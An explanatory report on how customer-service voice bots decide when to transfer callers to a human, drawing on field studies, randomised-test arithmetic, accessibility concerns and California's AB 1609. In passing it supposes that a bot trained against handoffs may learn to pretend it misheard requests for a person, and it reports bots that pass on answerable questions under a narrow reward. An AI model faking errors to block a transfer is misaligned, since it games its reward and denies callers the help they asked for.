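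The closest case in real customer service is the referral-programme chat bot built by Stoianov and colleagues. Their reward did not explicitly penalise handoffs, but most handoffs scored zero while a good written answer could score up to 1. When training compares attempts, this has a similar effect to a penalty. They tested the bot on 500 conversations that the company's older bot had left to human operators. The underlying model replied with a written answer in 72.3% of them before training and 88.9% after.

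Much of this change was probably an improvement. The share of written answers that an automated judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 68.6% to 8.6%. But the share of responses that met the customer's need, according to another automated judge, fell from 89.0% to 71.5%. Ignoring a request for an operator counted as an error on this measure, as did irrelevant answers, unnecessary questions and failing to acknowledge that a customer was upset. Stoianov and colleagues don't report these errors separately, so ignored requests may not have contributed to the fall.

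In the live test, conversations with the trained bot averaged 7.9 messages, compared with 15.1 for the older bot. This suggests the trained bot wasn't stalling customers with repeated questions, although the older bot worked through a tree of options and may have needed more messages anyway. Customers asked for an operator in 11.7% of conversations with the trained bot and 11.8% with the older one. They rated the trained bot 4.38 out of 5 on average and the older bot 4.45, a difference that could easily be chance.

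### What a late handoff costs

To set d, a company needs to know how much harm a delayed handoff does. The best available evidence comes from the Alibaba field experiment described earlier, although it involved text chats and customers didn't request the handoffs.

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats that the AI system started into four groups, by whether a worker took over and why. They paired each chat with a similar one that a worker handled from the beginning without the AI. The table shows the differences between the paired chats.

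| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called in a worker because the AI couldn't handle the problem | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called in a worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 954 | +50% | +6.0 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before the algorithm did | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 percentage points (p < 0.1) | −0.52 |
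| AI handled the whole chat | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are differences in logarithms. The table converts them to percentages.)

Handoffs came latest when customers were frustrated. On average, 57% of the exchanges in those chats took place before the worker took over, compared with 35% when the AI couldn't handle the problem and 40% when the worker stepped in first. The chats with frustrated customers were also the only ones after which more customers came back about the same issue.

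The chats were not randomly assigned to groups. Wang and colleagues matched them on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, so the matching doesn't account for how a chat developed. Every customer in the frustrated group had shown frustration or doubt by the time of the handoff, while many customers in the comparison chats stayed calm throughout. Some of the frustrated customers would have become just as unhappy talking to a person, so the table probably overstates the harm done by waiting.

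The ratings are even weaker evidence about timing. They fell by 0.86 when the AI handled the whole chat, almost as much as the 0.93 after a late handoff. Customers may simply have liked the AI's manner less, since they were no more likely to come back after chats it handled alone. Few customers left ratings, and the comparison for frustrated customers uses 446 rated chats.

Even taken at face value, the effect on repeat contact adds little to d. If each repeat contact costs as much as one handoff and c is 1, 6 more repeat contacts per 100 chats add only 0.06. Most of the 0.5 used above would have to come from the caller's lost time and dissatisfaction. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore set d too low to have much effect on the bot. The delay may matter more on the phone, where callers can't easily do something else while the bot keeps them talking.

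### The case for charging something

A bot can also go wrong if handoffs are free. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models an AI agent that can either act on its own judgement or pass a decision to a person. Passing it on costs the person some labour, and acting wrongly costs more. If a mistake costs R times as much as the labour, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − 1/R

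For example, if a mistake costs four times as much as the human's labour, the agent should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. As labour gets cheaper, this threshold approaches 100%, and if labour is free, the agent should escalate everything it isn't certain about. If mistakes cost no more than labour, the agent should never escalate. This is the case for a voice bot that is penalised for handing over but not for failing callers.

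Stoianov and colleagues saw a version of the opposite problem when they rewarded a bot based only on whether its sources supported its claims. The bot could score well by saying little, leaving part of the question unanswered or passing the customer to an operator. It gave written answers in 77.6% of the test conversations, compared with 81.2% under a reward that also credited covering what a human operator had said. It also met the customer's need less often (61.8% compared with 68.3%). The differences aren't large, but a bot that passes on questions it could have answered makes everyone else wait longer.

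Queues magnify this effect. Suppose one employee can handle 12 calls an hour and the bot transfers 10, arriving at random. The standard formula for a single queue, which assumes that call lengths vary widely, gives an average wait of

10 / (12 × (12 − 10)) hours = 25 minutes

If the bot could have handled two of those calls itself, keeping them would cut the average wait to 8 / (12 × (12 − 8)) hours, or 10 minutes. Larger teams have shorter waits, but their queues also grow steeply when staff have almost no spare time. The people waiting include callers the bot failed to help, so needless transfers harm the same callers that a penalty on handoffs can harm.

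The randomised part of the Alibaba experiment suggests that relieving staff of simple work helps other customers. Workers who had the AI finished the chats it couldn't take on about 2% faster than other workers, and got ratings 0.09 points higher. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched away from such chats less often to deal with other customers. The gain per chat was small, but these chats made up 94% of the total.

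A penalty for handoffs can account for this burden on other people, though a fixed penalty does so only roughly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several AI agents working on separate tasks for one person, who can answer only one question at a time, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* An agent that asks for something it could have looked up may delay one that needs the person. They proved that no rule that ranks each task only by its own circumstances always finds the best order for answering questions, because that order depends on everything else that is waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much the tasks delayed each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

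The same paper cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer service bots have escalation thresholds that staff can adjust when short-handed. On a phone line, a handoff delays nobody when an employee is idle, but it can delay dozens of callers when the queue is long. A fixed penalty based on the average delay will make the bot too reluctant to transfer calls at quiet times and too willing at busy ones.

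## How can designers tell habitual escalators from callers the bot failed?

If callers said why they wanted an agent, a bot could immediately transfer those it had failed and offer to help habitual escalators. Most just say "agent" or press 0, so designers have to infer the reason from other information about the call. The simplest clue is how soon the caller asks.

### How soon the caller asks

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, habitual escalators made 200 requests for a person and callers the bot had failed made 90. Suppose 85% of the habitual escalators ask on their first turn, compared with 10% of the callers the bot failed.

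| | Habitual escalators | Failed callers | Share that follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-turn requests | 170 | 9 | 9 of 179 (5%) |
| Later requests | 30 | 81 | 81 of 111 (73%) |

Overall, 31% of requests follow a failure, but a designer who knows the timing can revise that figure to 5% or 73%.

The same calculation works with odds, which make it easier to add more evidence. The odds that a request follows a failure start at 90 to 200, or 0.45. Callers the bot failed are six times as likely as habitual escalators to ask after their first turn (90% compared with 15%), so a request after the first turn raises the odds to 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, a probability of 73%.

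These percentages are invented, and real ones would change over time. If habitual escalators got used to hearing the bot out, and only half of them asked on their first turn, 45% of later requests would follow a failure. A better bot would also lower the share. If it reduced requests from callers the bot failed from 90 to 60, the share would be 64%. A designer who set a rule based on timing last year may therefore need to recalculate it.

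A first-turn request can also be the company's fault. The 5% includes only failures on this call, so a caller who gave up on the bot after an earlier bad experience is among the 170. The greeting can also put callers off, for example if it is in a language they don't speak or lists options that don't include their problem. A company can test this by playing each caller one of two greetings, chosen at random. If one greeting leads to fewer first-turn requests, the other is causing some of them.

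Some products already take timing into account. According to *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Intercom's bot Fin, which handles both chats and phone calls, normally hands over when a customer clearly asks for a person. If the customer tries to reach one right after Fin introduces itself, or says only "agent" or "support", Fin offers a handoff instead of making one immediately. A bare "agent" can be ambiguous, since a caller to a property-management line might mean the letting agent.

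### Errors and rephrasing before the request

If the bot has said "I didn't catch that" twice before the caller asks for a person, a failure is the obvious explanation. Suppose this happens before 60% of the later requests from failed callers and 15% of those from habitual escalators. The odds of a failure then rise from 2.7 to 2.7 × 4 = 10.8, a probability of about 92%. If it doesn't happen, the odds fall to about 1.3, a probability of 56%.

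A designer can't keep multiplying the odds for every new sign. Callers often rephrase because of the same recognition errors, so counting the rephrasing as separate, equally weighted evidence would raise the 92% to 98% even though the designer learned almost nothing new. One solution is to have people label a sample of conversations and use them to train a program to weigh all the signs together.

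IBM researchers did this for text chat in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (Sandbank, Shmueli-Scheuer and colleagues, 2017), using logs from two companies' chatbots, one for sales and one for technical support. Four experts marked conversations so bad that they would want a human to step in. At least three of the four agreed that 95 of the 1,100 conversations from the sales bot were this bad.

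A simple rule flagged any conversation in which the customer asked for a human or the bot replied that it wasn't trained to answer. It flagged about 180 conversations, of which about 50 (28%) were egregious, meaning outstandingly bad. Those 50 made up 54% of all the egregious conversations. The other 130 flagged conversations didn't all come from customers who simply preferred people, because a chatbot can also fail a customer in less serious ways.

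The researchers then trained a program on 16 features of each conversation. One was whether a request for a human had negative sentiment, and another was whether the bot gave a "not trained" reply to such a request. Others measured how often the customer rephrased and how often the bot repeated itself. The program found 79% of the egregious conversations, and 47% of those it flagged were egregious. Without retraining, it found 81% of the egregious conversations with the technical-support bot, compared with 12% for the simple rule, although there were only 16 to find. Sandbank and colleagues report the benefit of adding whole groups of features, so it isn't clear how much the two features involving requests for a human contributed by themselves.

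They also estimated why customers rephrased. In both egregious and ordinary conversations, 48% of the rephrasing followed a misunderstanding by the bot. Requests that the bot didn't support caused 18% of the rephrasing in egregious conversations and 14% in ordinary ones. The reason for rephrasing is therefore a weak way to distinguish the two kinds of conversation, though the amount of rephrasing may be a better one.

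Sandbank and colleagues, like Kim, left out very short conversations, in their case those with fewer than two turns, so a customer who typed "agent" and left would not have appeared in their data. Current language models can judge rephrasing and sentiment much better than the tools of 2017, but a one-word conversation would give them just as little evidence.

Phone logs also may not show that the bot misheard. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), simulated customers called several current voice bots. The bots completed 38.7% of tasks with clean audio, 27.4% with café chatter in the background and 8.6% with a television on. Two of the test set-ups ran without noise reduction, so a company might get better results with other settings. Some bots treated the television as the caller, answered it, or cancelled their own replies because of it. A log of such a call could contain clearly recognised sentences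 and no errors, so the caller's request for a person would seem to have no cause.

Designers should count only the recognition errors that came before the caller asked for a person. A bot that has learned to pretend it misheard such requests will log errors just after them.

### Tone of voice

Anger can be a sign that the bot has failed, but callers may also be angry about a bill, a late delivery or something unrelated to the company. And a caller the bot has misheard four times may stay polite.

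Bots sometimes treat anger as a reason to transfer a caller to a human. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, none of the simulated customers asked for a transfer and none of the tasks needed one, but the bots transferred 7.6% of the angry callers and 4.1% of the calm ones. A company that treated each transfer as evidence of a hard problem would overestimate how hard angry callers' problems were.

Frustration is also hard to measure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that questions distressed customers and directs them to the right team. Automated and human ratings of its conversations agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if the ratings were yes-or-no.

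A change in tone may be more informative than the tone at the start. In the Alibaba experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of each customer's first message from 1 (neutral) to 5 (severely negative). Customers whom the AI later passed to a human because they were frustrated or doubtful had started at an average of 1.73, almost the same as the 1.66 for those it helped without human involvement. Most of the frustration seems to have built up during the chat.

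Alibaba's system counts these handoffs separately from those for problems that the AI can't handle. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an earlier paper on text chat, instead counts both chatbot errors and negative emotions as failures that call for a handoff. Grouping the two together may be enough to decide when to bring in a person, but a designer who wants to fix the bot needs to know which one occurred.

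### The problem, and what the employee did about it

A bot is much more likely to fail on some problems than on others. In the Alibaba experiment, 73% of the chats that the AI completed alone were about payments and 3% were about after-sales service. Of the chats it passed on because it couldn't handle the problem, 41% were about payments and 20% were about after-sales service. A customer with an after-sales problem who asks for a person may therefore have a good reason, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Alibaba had classified all of these chats as suitable for the AI, so the differences across all its customers' problems are probably larger.

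Callers who ask for a person immediately haven't said what their problem is. In *How to handle users avoiding or circumventing Fin?*, a post on Intercom's community forum, a business reports that some customers open a chat with "Talk to a person" or "create a case". Because the conversation contains nothing else, the fields the AI normally fills in stay empty. The case waits in a general queue until reception staff find out what the customer wants and send it to the right team.

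The employee's actions after the transfer can fill part of this gap. If the employee only reads out a balance that the bot could have looked up, the bot could probably have handled the call. If the employee waives a fee that the bot isn't authorized to waive, the caller needed a person. To use this evidence, the company has to link the employee's records to the bot's, which may be in different systems.

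The length of the employee's conversation is a less reliable guide. Alibaba's workers sent an average of 8.9 messages when they took over from the AI because a customer was frustrated, and 10.0 when they took over because the AI couldn't handle the problem. As described earlier, workers put less effort into chats with frustrated customers, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean those customers had easier problems.

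An employee's decision to take over is also hard to interpret. Alibaba's data doesn't record whether workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so because of the problem or the customer's mood. Wang and colleagues read the chats and found cases of both. Workers got the same pay for a chat whether they or the AI handled it, so one who let the AI continue may have thought the chat was going well or may have wanted to avoid extra work.

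Employees could record a reason at the end of each call, including whether they thought the bot could have solved the problem. Their answers would help designers find missing features, but many employees don't know exactly what the bot can do, and some may worry that it will replace them.

### The caller's history

A caller's past requests help to predict the next one but, as with Ruth and Omar, they don't explain it. Most companies also have too little history for most callers to separate taste from habit. The statistical methods described earlier need at least four observations per person, but the customers in Wang and colleagues' matched chats had contacted Alibaba's customer service only 2.4 to 2.9 times on average in the first seven months of 2024.

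A longer call history won't separate habitual escalators from callers the bot fails every time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 callers always ask for a person out of habit, and another 40 always ask because the bot can't understand their speech. The other 760 ask only when the bot fails them, in about 7% of their calls. After five calls each, almost everyone who has asked all five times is from the first two groups, and one in six of them (40 of 240) is someone the bot has failed on every call. Waiting for ten or twenty calls wouldn't change that proportion.

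People's preferences also depend on the situation. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal AI assistants could remember how their users liked to be helped, such as whether to ask before acting. Each of the four simulated users had 14 such preferences, and 18 of the 56 differed between work and personal life. Each user also changed their mind five times over four months. Assistants that kept their notes in files chose correctly more often than those without a memory, but they also applied preferences in the wrong situations. A voice bot could make the same mistake if it remembered that a caller wanted a person for a disputed charge and assumed that they also wanted one to check a store's opening hours.

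A caller's transaction history may be more useful than a record of their requests. McKinsey describes a financial institution whose phone menu changes with each customer's history. If an online payment has just failed, the menu offers ways to fix it as soon as the caller verifies their identity. This gives the bot a likely reason for the call without assuming anything about how the caller feels about bots.

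### Judging the need separately from the handoff

With enough evidence about a call, a company can judge whether the call needed a handoff as well as whether one happened. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) built a system that turns a written policy into a program for checking conversations. One of their test policies, for customer-service chats, required a handoff if the user had raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any words. Messages that added a new condition, question or piece of information didn't count.

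The resulting program has a small language model answer two questions. The model reads the whole conversation to judge whether the policy called for a handoff, then only the bot's final reply to judge whether the bot made one. A few lines of ordinary code compare the answers. The 286 test conversations included all four combinations:

| | Bot handed over | Bot did not hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff warranted | 74 | 69 |
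| Handoff not warranted | 70 | 73 |

In this test set, a handoff was warranted in 51% of the calls the bot handed over and 49% of the calls it didn't, so whether the bot handed over a call barely predicts whether it should have. Real calls wouldn't divide so evenly, but the example shows why a company can't judge its bot by counting handoffs.

Splitting the question made the judgement more accurate. The weakest of three models was right 56% of the time when it had to apply the whole policy at once and 82% of the time with the program. The strongest improved from 69% to 95%. (A rival method, which allowed the models some intermediate reasoning, did slightly better with the two weaker models but worse with the strongest.)

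The errors came partly from deciding what counts as the same request. In one conversation, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived, asks again after the tracking page shows that someone signed for the parcel, and asks a third time after checking with everyone at the address. An early version of the program counted three requests and marked the conversation as one the bot should have handed over. Under the policy, the bot was right not to, because the tracking information had changed the case from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery.

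Many customers would disagree with that verdict. Mazza and Levi measured whether a bot followed its policy, not whether the policy was good. Taken literally, the policy would make it a mistake to transfer a caller who asks for a person once, at the start of the call. A company that wants to honour such requests would need a different first question, but it could still keep the two judgements separate.

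Fin's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (2025) describes a more detailed kind of log. A model decides whether the bot should hand over to a person, offer to do so or keep going, and assigns one of eight reasons, such as an angry customer, a request for a person or a rule set by the business. On test data, it matched the correct decision in 97.4% of cases and the correct reason in 97%. But the log could record "request" both for customers who ask for a person out of habit and for those who ask because the bot failed them.

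### The outcome nobody sees

A transcript can't show what would have happened if the bot had acted differently. When the bot transfers a caller who says "agent", nobody finds out whether it could have helped. If a company transfers every such caller immediately, it can't learn this by recording more calls.

This makes some common claims hard to check. Intercom says most customers accept an offered handoff even if its bot Fin could have resolved the issue, but it doesn't explain how it knows what Fin could have done. The claim is plausible, and if it's true, accepting the offer is weak evidence that the bot had failed.

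Matching similar conversations, as Wang and colleagues did with Alibaba's chats, estimates how well a worker would have done from the start, but not how well the AI would have done if nobody had taken over. The chats that workers left to the AI aren't a fair comparison, because they were probably going better.

Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, faced the same problem in a setting where a cheaper AI model can hand a task to a stronger one. They point out that a "do not hand off" label is ambiguous because the cheaper model may have been doing fine, or the stronger model may have been unable to complete the task either. To distinguish these cases, they had both models attempt every training task from the beginning. Only tasks that the cheaper model failed and the stronger one completed provided direct evidence about when to switch.

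A company can't run the same phone call twice. It could have a language model play the caller, but whether a simulated caller accepts the bot's help depends on how designers built the simulation. To learn about real callers, the company has to randomly vary how it treats them.

### A randomised test

Suppose 2,000 callers ask for a person on their first turn. The company transfers a randomly chosen half immediately. The bot offers the other half help once and transfers anyone who asks again. The company then checks which callers contact it again over the next seven days.

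| | Transferred at once | Offered help once |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Served by the bot, no repeat contact | 0 | 240 |
| Hung up | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |

The bot could therefore serve 24% of the callers who immediately ask for a person, but abandonment would rise by 6 percentage points, or one extra hang-up for every four callers served. Given the sample sizes, the true share served could be anywhere from about 21% to 27%, and the true increase in hang-ups from about 4 to 8 points.

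Most of the other 680 callers who got the offer would ask again and reach a person slightly later. Some would accept the bot's help and then have to call back. The test doesn't show that all 680 are habitual escalators, since the bot may have misheard some of them or been unable to solve their problem. It also doesn't show why the 240 had asked for a person. They may have expected the bot to be worse than it was, or only mildly preferred a person.

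The company should compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including callers who refused the offer. Comparing only callers who accepted the offer with those the company transferred would make the bot look better than it is, because people with simple problems are more likely to accept.

It should also count the problems that staff solved. Suppose staff solved 860 problems in the first group, while in the second the bot solved 240 and staff solved 590, for a total of 830, all without the caller having to call back. The offer would then have saved a lot of staff time but left 30 more people without a solution. A difference of 30 could just about be due to chance in groups of 1,000, so a company worried about a loss of this size would need a larger test.

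Each caller should stay in the same group for the whole test. Someone who gets an immediate transfer on Monday and an offer of help on Wednesday may react to the change instead of the offer. Fixed groups also let the company see whether people who got the offer hang up sooner or get angrier on later calls.

The results can then show which signs are useful. For example, the bot might serve 150 (50%) of the 300 callers whose online payment had just failed, but only 90 (13%) of the other 700. The company could offer the bot's help to the first group and transfer the second immediately. If the company looks at many groups, some will stand out by chance, so it should confirm the pattern with new callers.

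Fin also ran a randomised test when it introduced the model described above. The new system resolved significantly more conversations than the previous one and reduced the cost of each resolution by about 3%. This shows that the whole system improved, but not how many of the customers who asked for a person Fin could have helped, because the test didn't compare transferring those customers immediately with offering them help.

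### Disability, accent and language

Some people ask for an agent early because they expect the bot not to understand them, and they are often right. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) notes that speech recognition creates barriers for people who stutter and for those with dysarthria, which makes speech unclear, or aphasia, which impairs language. These callers may find it much easier to say one word or press 0 than to explain a problem to a machine. If the bot classifies callers only by how early they ask, it will label these people habitual escalators.

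*Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that someone who stutters and also speaks a regional dialect faces two biases at once, and that few voice systems can handle the combination. It also describes how tiring it is to keep adjusting one's speech for a machine. So a caller who could make the bot understand after three attempts may reasonably prefer not to try.

Current bots still have these problems. In an example from *τ-Voice* (2026), a set of tests for voice bots, a customer with an accent unfamiliar to the bot calls from a noisy place. The bot mishears the customer's name and can't confirm their identity, so it can't do anything else for them.

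The average error rate may hide such failures. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), a research survey, systems can get important words wrong when patients or clinicians mix two languages, even if overall recognition looks acceptable. For example, a bot might correctly transcribe every word in a sentence except the name of the drug.

The survey also reports that some groups are less willing than others to use voice bots, regardless of how well the bots understand them. So if people with a particular accent ask for a person more often, poor speech recognition isn't necessarily the cause. The company can't determine the cause from first-turn requests, because the word "agent" is very little evidence of how well the bot would understand the caller's other words.

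A randomised test can help, as long as the company looks beyond the average. Suppose the bot often mishears 100 of the 1,000 callers to whom it offers help:

| | Callers the bot often mishears | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers offered help | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Served by the bot | 5 (5%) | 235 (26%) | 240 (24%) |
| Hung up | 25 (25%) | 55 (6%) | 80 (8%) |

The total is the same as before, but the offer works reasonably well for most people and badly for this group. In this group, the bot helps five callers for every 25 who hang up. A company that saw only the total might introduce the offer for everyone.

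To find such a group, the company could recruit volunteers who describe their own speech and pay them to test the bot. Software that guesses a caller's disability or ethnic background from their voice would often be wrong, and it would create sensitive records about people who never agreed to it. During ordinary calls, the company could transfer anyone the bot has trouble understanding, whatever the reason. That wouldn't help people who ask for a human before saying anything else, so an early request may deserve more trust than the 5% figure suggests.

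### Consent and caller records

The randomised test also delays some callers who have clearly asked for a person. Asking each caller for consent first would add another question before the transfer, and those who agreed would probably be more patient than the rest. A company could instead announce publicly that it tests its phone system, limit the delay to one offer, and always transfer on the second request. It should exclude lines where even a short delay could do serious harm, such as medical advice or fraud reports, and decide in advance how many extra hang-ups would make it stop the test.

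To measure repeat contact, the company has to link a person's calls, but only for the seven-day follow-up. After that, it can delete the links and keep the totals. A permanent label such as "habitual escalator" is harder to justify, because callers wouldn't know about it and couldn't correct it, and it might make it harder for them to reach a human agent.

A bot that treats each phone number as one caller might label the wrong person a habitual escalator. A family or office can share a number, and some people call for someone else, as John McGing did when he called the Social Security Administration for his son. A father's habit of asking for a human agent could then affect how the bot responds to his son.

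Companies could also offer customers an account setting such as "always connect me to a person." People with speech disabilities could use it without having to disclose or explain anything. Customers should be able to change the setting easily, since their needs may change or the bot may improve. The setting would also be better evidence of what these customers want than a guess based on past calls, though it wouldn't show whether they chose it because of a bad experience with the bot.

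## How should a bot respond to the request, and how should that be rewarded?

Most callers will not have chosen such a setting, so the bot needs a default response when someone says "agent". It could transfer the call at once, ask the reason for the call to find the right queue, offer help once before transferring, or make the caller ask several times. None of the tests described so far compared two of these policies directly, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence and some arithmetic.

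### Four possible responses

Transferring callers as soon as they ask is the easiest policy to get right, because the bot doesn't have to guess why they asked and callers it has already failed don't have to argue with it. A caller who just says "agent" may also know, for example, that only an employee can approve what they want. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated calls for testing voice bots, includes sample instructions for an airline's bot to offer a transfer if the caller asks for one, if two attempts have made no progress, or if a valid claim exceeds the bot's authority. Only a live agent can waive a change fee because of a bereavement, so a caller who needs this is right to ask for a person however good the bot is. But if the bot transfers everyone who asks, staff also get problems it could have solved, and other callers wait longer.

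Asking the reason for the call makes sense if the company has more than one queue. If the question takes 10 seconds and a caller who reaches the wrong department loses 5 minutes, asking saves time as long as it prevents a wrong transfer in more than one of every 30 calls. It also gives the employee a starting point and puts the reason for the call in the log. But the answer should affect only where the call goes. If the caller says "my bill" and the bot starts explaining the bill, it has gone back to trying to solve the problem. Callers who don't answer, or who just say "agent" again, should still be transferred.

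Some callers will give false answers. Besides the cancellation trick mentioned earlier, Komando (2026), in *Companies are finally bringing humans back*, suggests asking for new service, because sales lines answer fastest and can transfer the call. Answering sales calls first therefore gives other callers a reason to pretend they want to buy something.

A single offer of help suits callers who have misjudged the bot. It should be specific and mention the wait, since Kagan and colleagues found that more people chose the chatbot when the screen showed average times and waits were long. The bot might say, "The wait is about 12 minutes. I can check whether your payment went through, or put you in the queue." Better still, it could put the caller in the queue first and offer help during the wait, so that the caller could accept or refuse without waiting longer for an agent. An offer makes less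 sense after the bot has misheard someone three times, because the bot would be offering more of what has just failed.

The case for requiring several requests is mainly that it saves money. A company might also argue that anyone who really needs a person will ask again, but asking again shows patience as much as need. If 8% of callers hang up each time the bot refuses, three refusals lose 1 − 0.92³, or 22%, and some of those people will have had the most urgent problems. (A bot that isn't sure it heard the word "agent" can reasonably check once, which is different from refusing.)

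Refusals also make the company's records less reliable. Komando describes a reader who shouted "representative" at his internet company's phone system for 20 minutes without success. She advises callers stuck in a loop to talk nonsense three times, because most systems then transfer the call. In the log, a caller who does this looks the same as one whose speech the bot kept mishearing. She also suggests pressing # when the system asks for an account number, which could look like a failure to find the account. It is unknown how many callers use these tricks, but they have little reason to try them if the company transfers them when they ask.

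A reasonable default is to transfer callers immediately if the bot has already failed them, and to offer the bot's help at most once to those who ask for an agent at the start. A company with several departments can add a routing question. Making callers ask repeatedly has little benefit beyond the saving, part of which comes from people giving up.

### When a transfer saves the caller time

The right moment for a transfer also depends on how busy staff are. Horvitz and Paek developed a rule for VoiceDialer, Microsoft's internal directory line, that compares the caller's expected time with the bot and with an operator. In simplified form, the expected remaining time with the bot is

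p × (t_fail + W) + (1 − p) × t_success

where p is the chance that the call will end up with an operator anyway, t_fail is the average time before that happens, and t_success is the average time the bot needs if it succeeds. W is the time needed to get help from an operator, including the queue. The rule transfers the call when the result is greater than W. (The full formula adds up several kinds of success and failure, each with its own probability and duration.)

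Take a call with an even chance of success, where t_fail is 40 seconds and t_success is 20. If an operator could help within 30 seconds, staying with the bot would take 0.5 × (40 + 30) + 0.5 × 20 = 45 seconds on average, so the rule transfers the call. If the operator would take 120 seconds, staying would take 90, so the caller stays. Rearranging the formula shows where the decision changes:

W = t_success + t_fail × p / (1 − p)

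In this example, that is 60 seconds.

The software has to re-estimate these quantities each time the caller speaks. Horvitz and Paek trained models to do this using VoiceDialer's logs. Useful clues included the recogniser's confidence scores, how many names the caller had tried, and whether the same name kept appearing among the recogniser's guesses. For callers who didn't hang up, the models predicted the call's outcome correctly 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the step. That was 13 to 23 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome.

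Horvitz and Paek then replayed logged calls that the models hadn't seen, assuming waits of between 0 and 120 seconds. Of the callers who had asked for an operator, the rule would have transferred all before they asked if there were no wait, and fewer of them early as the assumed wait grew. Among all callers who had ended up with an operator for any reason, the share transferred early fell more slowly, and the average time saved was larger but varied more. With waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, the rule shortened the average call.

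A replay can't show how callers would have reacted to an unexpected transfer. The simulation also assumed that operators solve every problem immediately and that an extra transfer doesn't lengthen the queue. Because the rule counts only the caller's time, it sends every caller to an operator whenever one is free.

Horvitz and Paek also outlined a fuller version, which they didn't simulate. It adds the cost of staff, callers' frustration with errors, and the loss to the company when someone hangs up, whether on the bot or in the queue. For example, suppose that after an immediate transfer 90% of callers reach a person, at a cost of $5 each in staff and waiting time, and 10% hang up in the queue. If they stay with the bot, it solves half the problems at almost no cost, 30% of callers reach a person later at a cost of $6, and 20% hang up. If a hang-up costs the company D dollars, the two options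 cost

transfer now: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × D = 4.5 + 0.1D

stay with the bot: 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × D = 1.8 + 0.2D

Transferring is cheaper if D, the cost of losing a caller, is more than $27. Most companies don't know this cost.

Horvitz and Paek designed the rule to transfer people before they ask, and VoiceDialer already gave an operator to anyone who pressed 0. Using the same rule to decide whether to honour a request would be a mistake. The request changes the estimates, because someone who has asked once is likely to ask again. If p rises from 50% to 80% in the first example, the decision changes at 180 seconds (20 + 40 × 4) instead of 60.

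The time-based rule also doesn't account for what the caller wants. A caller who would rather wait ten minutes for a person than spend two with the bot isn't necessarily miscalculating. They may need an employee's authority or dislike being screened. Once someone has asked for a person, the time estimates are more useful for informing them than for justifying a refusal.

### What the law requires on a call

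In California, large companies will soon have less freedom to refuse a caller's request for a human agent. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on September 28, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue that serve customers in California, wherever they are based. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, it applies to phone and digital customer service in general, so it covers old phone menus as well as voice bots.

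Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out what this means for a phone call:

- During regular business hours, callers must have a simple way to ask for a person, such as a commonly understood command, a menu option or a spoken request.
- The company must make a good-faith effort to connect the caller within 15 minutes of the request, or give them a specific appointment within one business day.
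- Once the caller has reached an employee, the company must try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and all waiting to one hour in total.
- If a reasonable caller would probably mistake the bot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one, in the same medium.

The law exempts consumer reporting agencies and hospitals providing patient care, along with certain emergencies, utility services and lines used only between businesses. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A missed deadline isn't automatically a violation. According to National Law Review, commercially reasonable standards designed for compliance count as good faith. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but they may be able to base a claim under California's unfair competition law on a violation.

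An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, written before the bill became law, defines a customer as a person living in California according to their account address. When a caller says "agent" during the greeting, the bot hasn't yet identified the account, so companies may find it simpler to give every caller the same option.

The law lets bots answer first, and 15 minutes leaves plenty of time for a routing question or one offer of help. Requiring several requests would be harder to defend, because the way of asking has to be simple and the 15 minutes start when the customer asks. A bot that logs "agent" as unrecognised speech would also leave the company without a record of that start time. When the queue is long, the company can book a callback instead of leaving the caller on hold or sending them back to the bot.

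Business groups objected to the deadlines. An earlier draft required a connection within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* argued that this ignored normal swings in demand and would force companies to hire more staff. The longer limit and the callback option in the final law partly address that objection. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that a fixed time limit would push employees to finish calls too quickly. The callback option reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

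In a September 4 letter, reported in TecnoAndroid's *California, legge anti chatbot*, the Chamber said the law should instead guarantee access to a person only when necessary. If the company or its bot decides what is necessary, a customer whose problem the bot has misunderstood may not qualify.

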